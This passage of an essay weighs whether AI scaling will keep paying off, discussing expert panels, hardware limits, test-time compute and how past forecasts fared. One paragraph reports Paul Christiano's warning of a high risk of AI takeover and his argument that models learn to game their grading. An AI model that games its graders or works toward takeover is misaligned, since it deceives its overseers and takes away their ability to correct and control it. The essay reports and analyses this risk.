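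The panel's judgement on data agrees with Epoch AI's supply estimates, but adds little independent support if it relies on them. The panel adds more on funding, writing that "AI is not yet paying its way" because the benefits don't yet show up in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. If training costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, the cost of a run would rise from $1 billion to $150 billion in four years, and investors could refuse to pay for it even if the scaling law still held.

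The AAAI and AI100 panels are not fully independent either. Wooldridge sat on both, and Peter Norvig, another AI100 panellist, contributed to AAAI's chapter on AGI.

### The case from physical limits

Tim Dettmers, a researcher known for methods that let large models run on cheaper hardware, makes a more detailed case against scaling in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025). Dettmers starts from the fact that computation is physical. A chip has to move numbers between memory and the circuits that do the arithmetic, and moving them farther takes more time and energy. Dettmers argues that the transformer is already close to the best design for such hardware, and that graphics chips' performance per dollar stopped improving in any fundamental way around 2018.

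On this account, later gains came from improvements that developers can make only once, such as representing numbers with fewer bits. Each halving, from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4, can roughly double the speed, but only two more halvings are possible before each number is a single bit. Dettmers also holds that steady progress needs exponentially growing resources. Better chips used to offset this growth, and he estimated that without them scaling would last perhaps one or two more years.

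His argument about AGI is also economic. He counts physical work as part of general intelligence, and he thinks that robot training data is too expensive and that general-purpose robots have too few profitable uses. One reader replied that care for elderly people and people with dementia would be valuable. Another pointed out that the brain runs on about 40 watts while leading AI systems use megawatts. The brain's efficiency shows that limits on graphics chips are not limits on computation in general, but it doesn't give developers a replacement they could buy within two years.

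Dettmers's case is much stronger if budgets level off along with hardware, as a rough calculation shows. If training compute grows fivefold a year while its cost grows 3.5-fold, each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute every year. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and takes 5.1 years to increase a millionfold. If chips stopped improving but spending kept growing at the same rate, the same increase would take 5.9 years. It would take 12.6 years if spending stopped growing as well, and probably longer, since many algorithmic gains depend on scale.

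His deadline has not fully passed, but the evidence from the first year is against him. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster, and Anthropic made progress without needing ever larger training runs.

ITU cites a different kind of sceptical evidence, Apple's study *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which reasoning models failed as puzzles became more complex. One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, whose shortest solution with $n$ discs has $2^n - 1$ moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time will complete the 1,023 moves for ten discs about 36 per cent of the time, and will almost never complete the 32,767 moves for 15. The answer grows exponentially longer even if the model has learned the rule perfectly, and a short program could print all the moves. Failure on long versions of this puzzle is therefore weak evidence of a barrier to learning.

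### The case that no barrier is near

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He argues that training rewards models for scoring well, which can differ from helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. He treats this flaw as a danger rather than a limit on scaling, since a model that learns to satisfy the grader can still become very capable.

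A takeover would require systems far more capable than today's, so Christiano evidently thinks it quite possible that progress will continue that far. But he did not forecast that scaling will be enough. Someone might consider a one-in-five chance of takeover high and still expect progress to stall. A takeover also wouldn't require a machine with every human ability, so he could agree with the AAAI majority about AGI and still be alarmed.

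Using extra computation after training offers a more specific reason to expect continued progress. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes models that improve only up to the amount of computation per task used in training from models that keep improving beyond it. He calls the ability to keep improving compute extrapolation. For example, a model trained on attempts of up to an hour might do still better when given a day. Developers could then reach higher performance on important problems without running day-long attempts throughout training.

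Tillman considers this ability recent and expects it to improve as models get better at managing long contexts and work in groups. The ability weakens Ord's argument that longer thinking brings poor returns, but does not refute it, because each further gain could still take several times as much computation.

### New methods, and soon

A middle view is that the next large gains will come from new methods, which may arrive soon. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI helping to find them. Pachocki does not claim that scaling will fail without them. The AI100 panel comes closer to saying that developers need new methods, but gives no date.

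OpenAI's o3 is a recent precedent. Lorica notes that its gain over GPT-4o came largely from RL, so an expert who considered only pretraining would have missed it. The part of Pachocki's prediction about AI's own contribution is less secure, because models from mid-2026 fell well short of a recent human invention in training methods in Epoch AI's experiment. Pachocki has seen unreleased models, but he also works for a company that benefits when people expect rapid progress.

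### How earlier predictions fared

Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, a late 2023 essay, relied on an Epoch AI estimate that 9 trillion words of high-quality text were available. At the growth rates of the time, language models would reach that limit around 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro has since trained on about 25 trillion words. The essay had acknowledged that models might get past the limit by training on repeated text or learning more from each document.

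It also predicted that performance on many tasks would level off near human level because models would run out of human knowledge to learn, just as a student who has mastered physics from 20 textbooks gains little from another 180. That prediction has done badly in mathematics. Recent models have produced new results there, and a computer can often check an answer that no person has written before. The prediction remains plausible for work that needs slow real-world experiments, such as testing a new product on customers.

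In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a machine-learning conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because computing power was growing but there was only one internet to train on. He expected agents, synthetic data and more computation when models are used to matter more. They did, but pretraining has also continued to improve. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a member of the AAAI panel, said in March 2025 that the benefits of conventional scaling had visibly plateaued about a year earlier. OpenAI's loss record later confirmed this for that period. But the plateau ended in February 2026, so extrapolating from the previous two years would have given a poor forecast of the next one.

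Some predictions that scaling would soon be enough have also failed. In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, wrote on Twitter that "the game is over" and that reaching AGI was now all about scale. GPT-4.5 later partly tested this claim: it was much larger than OpenAI's reasoning models but did not outperform them. But de Freitas had included better memory and innovative data in his list of things to scale, which makes his claim hard to refute and less useful as a forecast. Elon Musk predicted in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Model still estimated that AI was speeding up software research by a factor of only about 1.1.

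These are well-known cases rather than a representative sample, so they can't show how often either side is right. In these cases, sceptics repeatedly identified a real shortage or slowdown, then wrongly assumed that developers would have no substitute. Thompson and colleagues' cost projections failed in much the same way. De Freitas and Musk underestimated how much would depend on changes of method, or how long broad competence would take. The AI100 panel itself says few people five years ago predicted where AI would be today.

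Expert judgement is most useful on questions that cannot be answered from loss curves, such as whether a system that learns only during training could ever do a job that changes every week. Researchers who have tried to build memory or planning into machines know which attempts failed, and much of that knowledge is missing from scaling studies. Insiders' statements can also reveal something about unreleased models. But a panel's claim that data is running short, or a forum poster's claim that returns are diminishing, should be judged by the measurements behind it, however many experts repeat it.
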